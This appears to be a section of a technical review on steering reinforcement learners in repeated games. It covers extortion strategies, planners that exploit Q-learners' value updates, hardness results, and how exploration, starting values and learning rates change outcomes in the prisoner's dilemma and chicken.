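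steering player's payoff − 1 = χ × (learner's payoff − 1),

where 1 is the payoff from mutual defection and the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. If χ = 3, the steering player gains three times as much as the learner does, compared with mutual defection.

To achieve this, the steering player chooses its next move at random, with a probability that depends on both players' last moves. Press and Dyson give this strategy for χ = 3:

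| Last round: steering player, learner | Payoffs | Probability that the steering player now cooperates | Change from its last move | (Its payoff − 1) − 3 × (learner's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is the steering player's new probability of cooperating minus its last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. These changes must average zero over a long game, because the player's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so that column also averages zero. This is the extortion relation with χ = 3, and it holds however the learner plays.

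The learner can still choose how large the gains will be:

| Learner cooperates in | Learner's average | Steering player's average |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the rounds, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| All rounds | 1.91 | 3.73 |

If the learner always cooperates, the steering player cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The learner then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, nearly twice what it gets from always defecting, so cooperating is its best response. The steering player averages 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A higher extortion factor would raise the steering player's share, but the learner's payoff would approach 1, leaving it little reason to cooperate.

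Press and Dyson prove that the learner can't escape the relation by remembering more rounds or by changing its play quickly. The less the future counts, however, the fewer relations a player can enforce. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give exact conditions for enforcing a relation when later rounds count for less or play may stop after any round. Even tit-for-tat guarantees equal payoffs only in an infinitely long game.

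Another kind of zero-determinant strategy fixes the learner's average payoff at any chosen level from 1 to 3. For example, a steering player that cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four outcomes, in the order of the table above, gives the learner an average of 2 whatever the learner does. If the learner always cooperates, the steering player cooperates in two thirds of rounds, and the learner averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. If the learner always defects, the steering player cooperates in a quarter of rounds, and the learner averages 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. Press and Dyson suggest switching slowly between such strategies to reward any pattern in the learner's past moves, even an arbitrary one.

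### Would a Q-learner give in?

Press and Dyson's claim that cooperating is best concerns long-run averages. A Q-learner discounts the future and works from noisy estimates, which makes extortion harder. Suppose a learner's states record both players' last moves, and its discount factor is 0.9. Against the strategy with χ = 3, its correct action values are:

| Last round: steering player, learner | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
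|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 20.40 | 20.37 |
| Cooperate, defect | 18.24 | 18.01 |
| Defect, cooperate | 16.80 | 16.44 |
| Defect, defect | 15.12 | 14.61 |

Cooperating is better for the learner in every state, but after mutual cooperation it is better by only 0.03. With a discount factor much below 0.89, the learner would do better to defect in that state. Noise is a bigger problem, because the steering player's random moves make the learner's payoffs vary. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the learner's estimate of the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it would often defect by mistake. The steering player's gain over mutual defection would still be three times the learner's, but both gains would be smaller.

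A steering player can widen the margin by reacting more sharply. Cooperation probabilities of 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0 enforce the same relation and keep the same best payoffs, but raise the learner's margin after mutual cooperation from 0.03 to 0.33. Tit-for-tat gives a margin of 0.7, and the steering player's own moves add no noise. A Q-learner therefore has more difficulty learning to cooperate with an extortioner than with Godfather, and gets a lower payoff when it does.

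A stateless learner is unlikely to learn to cooperate with an extortioner at all. Once both players defect, the extortioner never cooperates first. The learner's first cooperative move earns it 0, and any reward comes a round later, when the learner may already be defecting again.

Tests of extortion against a Q-learner that is still learning are hard to find. Press and Dyson tested a gradient learner, which adjusts its probabilities of cooperating in small steps that raise its own payoff. With χ = 5, every run ended at the extortioner's best result, with payoffs of 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner. They didn't prove that this always happens. If the learner starts by always defecting, its first small step towards cooperation raises its payoff only if the two payoffs from one-sided defection, here 5 and 0, add up to more than twice the payoff from mutual defection.

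Other experiments also leave the question open. In *Understanding Extortion and Fairness in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Through Actor-Critic Learning Dynamics*, Geng and Chen (2025) studied learners that adjust a strategy using value estimates, which is a different method from Q-learning. Su and colleagues stored their strategy in a Q-table but held it fixed when they played it against eight zero-determinant strategies. In other work, agents learned through their own training to extort opponents, but those opponents were again gradient learners.

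### Refusing

If a learner understands that its opponent can also change strategy, it can refuse the extortion by always defecting. Press and Dyson compare its position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Against the strategy with χ = 3, always defecting lowers the learner's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. An extortioner that notices the refusal may lower its demand, perhaps as far as equal shares.

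Refusing to give in to an extortioner makes sense only if the extortioner is watching and willing to adjust. If it has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", the learner only hurts itself by refusing. A naive Q-learner treats every partner as fixed, so it has no reason to accept a loss now for a better offer later. It may defect because its estimates are wrong, but it can't defect to bargain.

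*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that an agent that knows its opponent can change could punish extortion. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), two agents that had learned to extort naive learners began to cooperate when they then trained against each other. This shift requires the agents to adjust their strategies, because two extortioners with fixed strategies hold each other to the payoff from mutual defection (*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, 2012).

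People often resist extortion. Chen and Fu (2022) describe experiments in which players did so out of concern for fairness, lowering the extortioner's payoff more than their own. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that people who knew they were playing a computer and had long enough to learn eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate strategies as with generous ones.

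## Planning over the learner's action values

Threats work poorly on a stateless learner, but its next move depends only on a few action values, which change by a fixed rule. A steering player that knows the rule can work out how each of its own moves will change the values, and choose the sequence of moves that gives it the highest payoff. Arslantas and colleagues developed a method for computing this sequence. It is the strongest known way to steer a Q-learner, but the steering player must know both payoff tables and the learner's learning rate, temperature and starting values, and must see every move.

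### The learner as a system to control

Engineers use control theory to choose inputs, such as the current in a motor, that bring a machine to a desired condition. Arslantas and colleagues treat the learner as the machine and the steering player's moves as the inputs. They model this as a Markov decision process, the kind of problem Q-learning was meant to solve. In such a process, a player passes through a series of states, and its move in each state determines its reward and the probability of each next state. Here the steering player, or planner, makes the decisions, and the learner is part of the environment.

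- The state is the learner's list of action values, q. For a learner with two actions it is a pair of numbers.
- The reward for move a is the planner's average payoff, r(q, a) = Σ σ(b) u(a, b). The sum runs over the learner's actions b, σ(b) is the softmax probability that the learner plays b, and u(a, b) is the planner's payoff.
- The next state depends on what the learner plays. With probability σ(b) it plays b, and its value for b moves toward the payoff it receives. All its other values stay the same, so there are only as many possible next states as the learner has actions.

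The planner cannot observe the learner's action values, so it calculates them. It starts from the known initial values and, after each round, looks up the learner's payoff and applies the learner's update rule. Its calculated values therefore match the learner's exactly throughout the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Arslantas and colleagues used, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.5 and mutual defection pays each −0.5. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets −1. The learner's two action values start at zero, its learning rate is 0.05 and its temperature is 0.01.

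| Planner | Learner | Planner's payoff | Learner's new values (cooperate, defect) | Chance that the learner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.5 | 0.025, 0 | 92.4% |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 0, 0.05 | 0.7% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | −0.05, 0 | 0.7% |
| Defect | Defect | −0.5 | 0, −0.025 | 92.4% |

The learner is equally likely to cooperate or defect in the first round, so the planner gains 0.25 on average by defecting and loses 0.25 by cooperating. In the second round, the learner will almost certainly cooperate if both players made the same move in the first, and defect if they made different moves.

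To weigh immediate payoffs against later effects, the planner assigns each state a worth v(q), the highest discounted total it can expect from there on:

v(q) = the maximum over a of [ r(q, a) + γ Σ σ(b) v(q′) ],

where q′ is the list of action values after moves a and b. The discount factor γ belongs to the planner, since this learner looks only at immediate payoffs. The best move in each state is the one that attains the maximum. Arslantas and colleagues prove that some best plan uses nothing but the current action values, so the planner can ignore the round number and the history that produced those values.

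### Solving the problem on a grid

An action value can be any number between two limits, so there are infinitely many states. Arslantas and colleagues divide the range of each value into equal intervals, which splits the state space into cells, and use one point to represent each cell. The planner then works backwards using dynamic programming. It computes its best move in every cell with one round remaining, uses those results to do the same with two rounds remaining, and so on. Because distant rounds count for little, the results soon converge, giving a table with one recommended move per cell. During the game, the planner finds the cell that contains its exact copy of the learner's values and plays the move listed there.

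Dividing each action value into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for a learner with two actions and 100 million for a learner with four. Against two learners, the planner has to track both lists of values, and Arslantas and colleagues used only 20 intervals per value for those runs.

On a coarse grid, the calculation misses small updates. If each point lies at the centre of its cell, a change registers only when it exceeds half an interval. At a learning rate of 0.05, the payoff must therefore differ from the current value by more than a tenth of that value's range with 100 intervals, or more than half the range with 20. The planner's running copy still includes smaller changes, but the plan does not account for them.

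### What planning gained

Arslantas and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8 for the planner and averaged their results over 100 trials. They compared a player's earnings as a planner to its earnings when both players were Q-learners. Each figure in the table is a discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of a single round's payoff.

| Game | Player as a Q-learner | Player as a planner |
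|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.1041 | 0.2051 |
| Random zero-sum game, four actions each | 0.4465 | 0.5340 |
| Two learners with the same aims as the planner | 0.1593 | 0.2396 |
| Two learners with aims opposed to the planner's | −0.1470 | −0.0810 |

The doubling in the prisoner's dilemma comes mostly from the start of the match, because at a discount factor of 0.8 the first ten rounds carry 89% of the weight.

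The frequency of cooperation shows how the game goes in the long run. Arslantas and colleagues' figures plot how often each pair of moves occurred, so the drop from 95% to 60% most likely refers to rounds in which both players cooperated. On that reading, two Q-learners average about 0.46 per round in the long run, far more than 0.1041. The planner averages at most 0.70, which it would get by defecting in the other 40% of rounds while the learner cooperated. The learner would then average −0.10, still well above the −0.5 it could guarantee itself by defecting.

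In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the planner gains by predicting the learner's moves rather than by cooperating. In matching pennies, another of Arslantas and colleagues' examples, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Two players who choose at random break even on average. If the learner's values for heads and tails differ by only 0.02, at a temperature of 0.01 it picks the higher-valued side 88% of the time. A planner that wins on matches can show that side too and win an average of 0.76 in that round. Each loss lowers the learner's value for that side, and the planner can calculate when the preference will switch.

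Planning can also help the learners. When two learners shared the planner's aims, all three players' averages rose from 0.1593 to 0.2396. When their aims opposed the planner's, each learner's average fell from 0.1470 to 0.0810.

Arslantas and colleagues also put one Q-learner, with payoffs of its own, in a game with two players whose payoffs were exact opposites.

| Who plans | Q-learner | First opponent | Second opponent |
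|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4280 | 0.3640 | −0.3640 |
| First opponent | 0.4875 | 0.4995 | −0.4995 |
| Both opponents | 0.4854 | 0.5092 | −0.5092 |

They remark that the learner benefits when the two planners compete. But the learner's payoff had already risen as much when only one of them planned, so competition doesn't explain the gain. The second opponent did slightly worse by planning than by running Q-learning, which could not happen if the planning were exact. The first planner has a strategy that guarantees its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, so it should earn at least as much against a Q-learner as against a second planner. The cause may be the grid, which had 20 intervals in the run with one planner and 100 in the run with two, or it may be chance variation across the trials.

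### How much the error bound guarantees

Arslantas and colleagues prove a limit on the error that the grid introduces. If every list of action values lies within a distance Δ of the point that represents it, the computed worth of a state differs from its true worth by at most

Δ √|B| · max|u| / (τ(1 − γ)³),

where |B| is the number of actions the learner has and max|u| is the size of the planner's largest payoff. The proof relies on softmax being smooth: learners with similar values choose their moves with similar probabilities. A low temperature makes those probabilities more sensitive, hence the τ in the denominator. Two of the three factors of 1 − γ reflect how far a small difference in the values can alter all later payoffs, and the third arises because the planner rounds again in every round.

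With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.8, the bound is 12,500 · Δ √|B| · max|u|. In the prisoner's dilemma each action value has a range of 1.5, so 100 intervals give cells 0.015 wide, Δ is about 0.011, and the bound is 188. No discounted total in this game can exceed 5 in absolute value, so the bound guarantees nothing. The measured gain from planning is about 0.5 in the discounted total, and lowering the bound to 0.5 would take 37,500 intervals per value, or 1.4 billion cells.

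The bound is loose partly because rounding can seriously distort the planner's predictions. At a temperature of 0.01, for example, shifting one value by the width of a single cell turns an even choice into an 82% preference. The bound grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, and the proof does not cover an ε-greedy learner, whose usual action changes abruptly when two values cross.

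The case for planning therefore rests on the simulations. Their results hold despite the loose bound, because the approximate plan earned the payoffs in the table when run against actual Q-learners. The best possible plan would earn at least as much on average. A more serious limitation is that the simulations cover only a few games, all with the same learning rate and temperature.

### A plan worked out by hand

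A small example, constructed for illustration and not taken from a published result, shows how a planner can defect often without losing the learner's cooperation. The game is Littman and Stone's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and always plays the action with the higher value. Its value for defecting is 1, as it would be after long mutual defection, and its value for cooperating is somewhat higher.

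While the learner cooperates, its value for defecting stays frozen at 1. Its value for cooperating, q, changes to 0.9q + 0.3 when the planner cooperates and to 0.9q when the planner defects. Suppose the planner alternates between the two. If H is the value after a cooperative move, the value after the next defection is 0.9H, and the following cooperative move must bring it back to H:

H = 0.9 × 0.9H + 0.3, so H = 0.3/0.19 ≈ 1.58.

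The value therefore alternates between 1.58 and 1.42. Both are above 1, so the learner cooperates forever. The planner's payoff alternates between 5 and 3, an average of 4, and the learner's between 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Against the same moves, the learner would have averaged 3 by defecting in every round. It doesn't discover this because it never tries defecting. A learner that explored would sometimes defect and update its frozen value for defecting.

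The planner can defect in more than half the rounds. If it cooperates in a fraction p of them, the learner's payoffs average 3p, and over a long game its value for cooperating does too. That value has to stay above 1, so p must exceed one third. The planner's average payoff is 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p, which approaches 4.33 as p falls towards one third.

How close the planner can get depends on the learning rate, because the value must stay above 1 in every round and not just on average.

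| Planner's behaviour | Share of rounds in which it cooperates | Range of the learner's value for cooperating | Planner's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 1/2 | 1.42 to 1.58 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Cooperate, defect, cooperate, defect, defect | 2/5 | 1.07 to 1.33 | 4.20 | 1.20 |
| Defect whenever the value will stay above 1 | 5/13 | 1.01 to 1.30 | 4.23 | 1.15 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 1/3 | Falls below 1 | At most 1 | At least 1 |

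The rule in the third row settles into a cycle of 13 rounds. At a learning rate of 0.01, each defection by the planner lowers the learner's value for cooperating by much less, and the planner earns about 4.32 with the same rule. In the last row, the planner defects slightly too often and the learner starts defecting. Defecting always gives the learner at least 1, so this learner never goes back to cooperating.

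No plan can average more than 4.33 against this learner in the long run, because that is the most the game's payoffs allow the planner when the learner averages at least 1. The learner's average cannot stay below 1 because it cooperates only while it values cooperating at 1 or more, and it gets at least 1 whenever it defects. An extortioner's best payoff also approaches 4.33 as its extortion factor grows, but extortion works only on a learner with a memory. The planner gets almost as much from a learner with no memory, which is far more than the stage game's Stackelberg value of 1.

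### The cost of planning

The grid quickly becomes unmanageable as the learner's table grows. With 100 intervals for each of a memory-one learner's eight action values, it would have 10¹⁶ cells. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) studies a computer-security game that has this problem. The attacker plans, while the defender runs Q-learning to choose which of three connected assets to protect. The defender has a separate set of values for each combination of compromised and secure assets, 36 values in all. Even two intervals per value would give 69 billion cells.

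They replaced the grid with a neural network that estimates the attacker's future payoff from the 36 numbers, and trained it on five million sample tables at each of 50 stages. They report that the attacker significantly outperformed the naive defender. Their error bound has the same form as the grid's, but Δ is now the greatest distance from any possible table to the nearest sample. The bound is loose because five million samples leave wide gaps in 36 dimensions, and the higher discount factor of 0.95 loosens it further.

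A steering player can also search among simple strategies instead of finding the best plan. Damer, Gini and Rosenschein (2019), in *The Gift Exchange Game*, did this in a game where two players take turns picking a point on a circle of radius 1. One coordinate is the picker's own payoff and the other is its opponent's. The steering player's reply depends only on the payoff its opponent last gave it, and the opponent gradually learns its best response using UCT, a tree-search method. Damer and colleagues looked for the best reply rule with simulated annealing, a trial-and-error search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

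The steering player can demand a payoff as close to 1 as it likes when its opponent already best responds. A learning opponent, however, takes longer to find out that it benefits from meeting a greedier demand. The search therefore found greedier and more punitive rules for patient steering players, which can wait while the opponent learns. An impatient player would be worse off using those rules.

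Against some learners, the planner can compute an optimal strategy exactly. *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) studies a learner that runs Hedge, a no-regret rule that makes an action's probability grow exponentially with the total payoff that action would have earned so far. In a zero-sum game with two actions each, the learner's action probabilities depend only on the difference between its two totals, so the state is a single number. The number of possible move sequences doubles every round, but many of them lead to the same state, so the planner can find the best sequence by finding the longest path through a triangular graph of states.

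If neither player has an action that is always better and the payoffs are rational numbers, the planner's best sequence against a Hedge learner is a repeating cycle except for a short stretch at the end. The alternating plan against the Q-learner is also a repeating cycle. For example, if one move against the Hedge learner shifts the state by 2 and the other shifts it by 3 in the opposite direction, each five-round cycle uses the first move three times and the second twice.

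### Worst cases for other learners

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard planning can become in larger games. It studies count-based learners, whose behaviour depends only on how often the steering player has chosen each action. One such learner plays whichever action would have earned the most against all the steering player's past moves, a rule known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or follow-the-leader.

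Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact algorithm that finds the best plan for every possible combination of counts. If the steering player has n actions, the learner has m and the game lasts T rounds, the running time is proportional to n²mTⁿ. For 1,000 rounds, that is about 8 million steps with two actions each and more than 10¹⁷ with five. If the learner remembers only the last few rounds, Ahmadi and colleagues give a different algorithm that is exact and fast. For longer memories, they give a quicker method that guarantees at least half the best possible payoff, provided the steering player's payoffs are never negative.

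One of their games shows why short-sighted search can fail. The steering player has five actions and earns nothing until it has played four of them in exact proportions for 12,900 rounds. It can then collect a large payoff once. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, against ERM, guaranteeing even some fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

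They also measured how much the best plan gains over the best fixed commitment in random 25-round games against ERM. The gain was substantial in zero-sum games but consistently low in games where the players' interests could overlap. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore be unusually favourable to a planner.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a similar hardness result for mean-based learners, a class that includes Hedge. A mean-based learner gives very little probability to any action whose total payoff has fallen far enough behind another's. In games that are not zero-sum, no fast algorithm can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan, unless P = NP. Their proof builds a game around the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two linked. The steering player has to spend rounds making the learner favour an action before profiting from it,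 and actions that stand for linked points interfere with each other, so a nearly optimal plan would solve the problem.

Planning is much easier in zero-sum games against a no-regret learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in this setting a steering player can best respond in each round to the learner's current probabilities, and its average loss compared with the best plan shrinks towards zero. This doesn't contradict Ahmadi and colleagues' result, because ERM is not a no-regret rule.

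An ordinary Q-learner is neither count-based nor mean-based, so neither hardness proof applies to it. It isn't count-based because the order of the steering player's moves matters. In the worked example, if the learner's value for cooperating is 1.5, a cooperative move followed by a defection brings it to 1.485, while the same moves in reverse order bring it to 1.515. The learner isn't mean-based either, because under the alternating plan it keeps cooperating with certainty even though defecting would have earned it 1.5 more per round on average.

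The synchronous Q-learner, which updates all its values in every round, does fall under Ahmadi and colleagues' results. If its learning rate in round t is 1/t, each value is the plain average of what that action would have earned so far. If it also never explores, it always plays the action with the highest average, which is exactly ERM.

Both hardness results concern worst cases in games with many actions. When the number of actions is fixed, the running time of Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm grows only polynomially with the game's length. For a stateless Q-learner with two actions, dividing the range of each action value into 100 intervals gives a grid of 10,000 cells, however long the game lasts. An ordinary computer can quickly solve the planning problem on that grid.

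## How exploration, starting values and learning rate decide the result

The learner in the alternating example never explored and started with values that suited the planner. With other settings, the same moves can fail or backfire. Where no study is named, the numerical examples below are illustrative calculations. They use Littman and Stone's payoffs and, unless stated otherwise, a stateless learner that learns only from immediate payoffs, with a learning rate of 0.1.

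### Starting values

Suppose the steering player in chicken always defects. The learner then receives 1 for defecting and 1.5 for yielding (cooperating). Both of its values start at zero, so a coin toss decides its first action, and it never explores. If it defects first, the value of defecting rises to 0.1 while the value of yielding stays at 0, so it keeps defecting. The value of defecting climbs towards 1, and both players receive 1 in every round. The steering player's commitment to defecting works only if the learner yields first, because it then yields forever.

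Suppose both values start at 5, which is more than any payoff in the game. Whichever action the learner tries, the payoff is lower than that action's current value, so the value falls and the learner soon tries the other action. After round 63 it always yields, because by then its value for defecting is 1.49, below the 1.5 that yielding is worth.

Any starting value above 1 for yielding is enough to make the learner try it, because the value of defecting must eventually fall below that starting value. The learner corrects an overestimate by trying the action, but an underestimate can last forever because it keeps the learner from trying the action.

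The same applies to a learner with memory. Suppose a learner that remembers its own last action plays Godfather with a discount factor of 0.9, zero starting values and no exploration. If it defects in the first two rounds, it defects forever. If all its values instead start at 50, the discounted value of receiving 5 every round, it must end up cooperating. Its values can then only fall, and never below the correct ones, so it can settle only on an action whose estimated value is correct.

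Optimism also has a drawback for the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner whose values start at 5 cooperates 16 times with a partner that always defects, getting 0 each time, before it stops cooperating.

Programmers often start all values at zero, but whether that is optimistic or pessimistic depends on the payoffs. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 0, −1, −2 and −3, so zero would be optimistic. In Littman and Stone's games it is pessimistic. Arslantas and colleagues' learner also starts at zero, and after one round of mutual defection, which pays −0.5, it almost certainly cooperates. Adding 1 to every payoff would leave the game strategically the same, but mutual defection would then pay 0.5, and the learner would almost certainly defect after the same round. This learner is therefore easy to steer partly because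 of where zero lies on the payoff scale.

### Exploration helps a learner find the intended equilibrium

In chicken, exploration can move the learner that started at zero from defecting to yielding. Suppose it has settled into defecting, which it values at 1, and still values yielding at 0. After k trials of yielding, its value for yielding is 1.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), which first exceeds 1 at the eleventh trial. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the learner yields in 5% of rounds, so eleven trials take about 220 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 65.

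| Learning rate | Trials of yielding needed | Rounds at ε = 0.1 | Rounds at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 220 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 400 |

A learner that discounts the future takes longer, because its values are larger while the difference between the two payoffs is still only 0.5. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the learner values defecting at 10 and yielding at 0, it needs 29 trials, or about 580 rounds at ε = 0.1. Littman and Stone measured payoffs only after 25,000 rounds, which left ample time for this.

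Early exploration does more than later exploration to raise the value of yielding above that of defecting. If a learner tries both actions equally often from the start, both values rise from zero and the value of yielding is soon higher. Once the value of defecting has reached its full level, the learner tries yielding only occasionally, and those trials have to close the whole gap between the two values.

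Before the learner switches, the steering player loses about 2.5 per round for roughly 22/ε rounds. After the switch, exploration only lowers the steering player's average payoff, which is 3.5 − 1.25ε. Over a match of 30,000 rounds, the total loss is smallest when ε is about 0.04.

Softmax exploration helps less when a learner starts by seriously underestimating an action, because it rarely tries actions that look much worse. At a temperature of 0.1, a learner that values defecting at 1 and yielding at 0 tries yielding about once in 22,000 rounds. At a temperature of 1, it tries yielding in 27% of rounds, but even with the correct values of 1 for defecting and 1.5 for yielding, it yields only 62% of the time, which gives the steering player 2.56 per round. At a temperature of 0.1, the steering player would get 3.48 per round if the learner ever discovered that yielding is worth more.

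For choosing among equilibria, then, some exploration helps the steering player unless the starting values already do the job.

### Exploration both teaches and disturbs cooperation

When a steering player uses both rewards and punishments, the learner has to discover more than one thing. Suppose the learner that remembers its last action is stuck in mutual defection with Godfather, and has learned the value of defecting but values cooperating at 0 in both of its states. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it needs 15 trials, or about 300 rounds, to learn that cooperating after a defection is better than defecting again.

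At that stage the learner still defects as soon as Godfather forgives it, so the two players take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. Cooperating every time is better, but at first only slightly, since the learner compares 26.7 with 26.3. The learner needs more than 40 further trials, or about 1,800 rounds, to find this out. Without exploration it would never have left mutual defection.

The same exploratory moves also set off punishments, which under some strategies end cooperation permanently. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. With Littman and Stone's payoffs, a learner's best response to grim trigger is to keep cooperating if its discount factor is above one half. But in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) ran a Q-learner against a grim-trigger partner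 and found that a single exploratory defection made the partner defect from then on, so the learner could gain no more experience of cooperation.

Exploration does more damage when both players do it. *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2021) calculates how often each outcome occurs when two players follow a fixed strategy but sometimes explore. With two tit-for-tat players, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of rounds. At ε = 0.1, two players using a grim trigger that remembers only the last round both cooperate in fewer than 3% of rounds.

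Godfather and its learner cooperate much more often, in about 90% of rounds at the same exploration rate. Godfather never explores, and the learner responds to a punishment by cooperating rather than copying it. Exploration helps sustain cooperation if the steering player's punishments are short and harms it otherwise.

### Exploration loosens the hold on an exploited learner

In the alternating example, the value of defecting stays at 1 and the value of cooperating moves between 1.42 and 1.58. If an exploring learner defects while the planner is cooperating, it receives 5 and the value of defecting rises to 1.4. If the planner kept alternating regardless, the learner would switch to defecting two rounds later. A planner that tracks the values can prevent this by cooperating once more before it resumes alternating.

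If the learner makes a second stray defection while the planner cooperates, the value of defecting rises to 1.76 and the learner switches to defecting. The planner must then defect until the value of defecting falls below that of cooperating, which takes three rounds if cooperating is valued at 1.58 and six if it is valued at 1.42. Under strict alternation it takes six, because a stray defection can coincide with the planner's cooperation only when the value of cooperating is at its lowest.

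At ε = 0.1, the learner randomly defects against a cooperating planner about once in 40 rounds, so it first switches to defection after about 80 rounds. When it goes back to cooperating, its value for defecting is still about 1.40, and one more such random defection makes it switch again. From then on, the planner gets about 40 rounds of alternating play for every six or more rounds of punishment. By a rough calculation, the planner still averages somewhat more than 3 per round, compared with 4 without exploration and 1.2 if it always defected.

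The planner can't prevent these breaks by cooperating more often. Even if it cooperated in every round, the learner's value for cooperating would approach 3, and seven random defections would push its value for defecting above that. At ε = 0.1, this takes about 140 rounds.

Exploration does give the planner a way to recover if it has defected too often and lost the learner's cooperation. The learner will try cooperating again, but the planner can reward it only by cooperating in the same round, and it can't know when that round will come. Each time the planner cooperates and the learner defects, the learner gets 5 for defecting. On balance, exploration hinders a steering player that wants to hold the learner in an action that is bad for the learner.

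### The learning rate

A lower learning rate makes the learner harder to move but easier to keep in place afterwards. At a learning rate of 0.01, persuading the learner in chicken takes ten times as many rounds as at 0.1. But in the alternating example, each stray defection moves the value of defecting only a hundredth of the way towards the payoff received. The average payoff from these defections is 3, so it takes about 29 of them, or roughly 570 rounds, to raise that value to 1.5.

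Strict alternation does not work on a fast learner, because each defection erases too much of the value the learner gained from the planner's last cooperation. The learner's value of cooperating falls as low as 3(1 − α)/(2 − α), which is above 1 only if the learning rate α is below one half. With a faster learner, the planner would have to cooperate more often than it defects.

A low learning rate also smooths out random payoffs. In Conitzer's game, when the steering player mixes almost evenly, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation of the learner's estimates from about 0.11 to 0.035. That is still larger than the 0.02 difference between the average payoffs, so the learner would choose wrongly much of the time.

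### What researchers have tested against a fixed partner

No published experiment appears to vary a Q-learner's exploration rate, temperature, learning rate or starting values against a partner that plans over the learner's action values. Littman and Stone used one combination of settings, and so did Arslantas and colleagues. The effects described so far on Bully, Godfather and the alternating plan are therefore deductions from the update rule, not experimental findings.

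The closest direct test is *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023), which pits a stateless Q-learner against a slow, random form of tit-for-tat. A cooperating partner switches to defection with probability 1% per round if the learner cooperates and 5% if the learner defects. A defecting partner returns to cooperation with probability 5% per round, but only if the learner cooperates.

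In one version, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2.5 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0.5 for cooperating against a defector. A learner that always cooperated would average 1.75, and one that always defected would average 1. Compte started the learner with a defecting partner and a slight preference for defecting, ran 100,000 rounds, and averaged the learner's payoff over the last 80,000.

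| Learning rate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.26 |

The learner did badly at all twelve settings. More exploration helped a little, and the learning rate hardly mattered. Compte attributes this to a "Q-trap", in which the learner defects, so the partner keeps defecting, and when the learner occasionally tries cooperating, it again earns less than it would by defecting. High exploration and learning rates help the learner escape, but they also make it abandon cooperation quickly when the partner next defects.

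When Compte lowered the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 2.5 to 1, the learner averaged between 1.22 and 1.45 and did best at the lowest learning rate. The change removed the temptation to defect, so the learner no longer had to react quickly to avoid poor results, and slow learning preserved its long periods of cooperation.

Starting values mattered even more. Compte notes that a learner that initially prefers cooperation and never explores plays the best possible strategy forever. This is good evidence that a stateless learner's settings can defeat a conditional strategy. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the partner followed fixed probabilities regardless of the learner's values.

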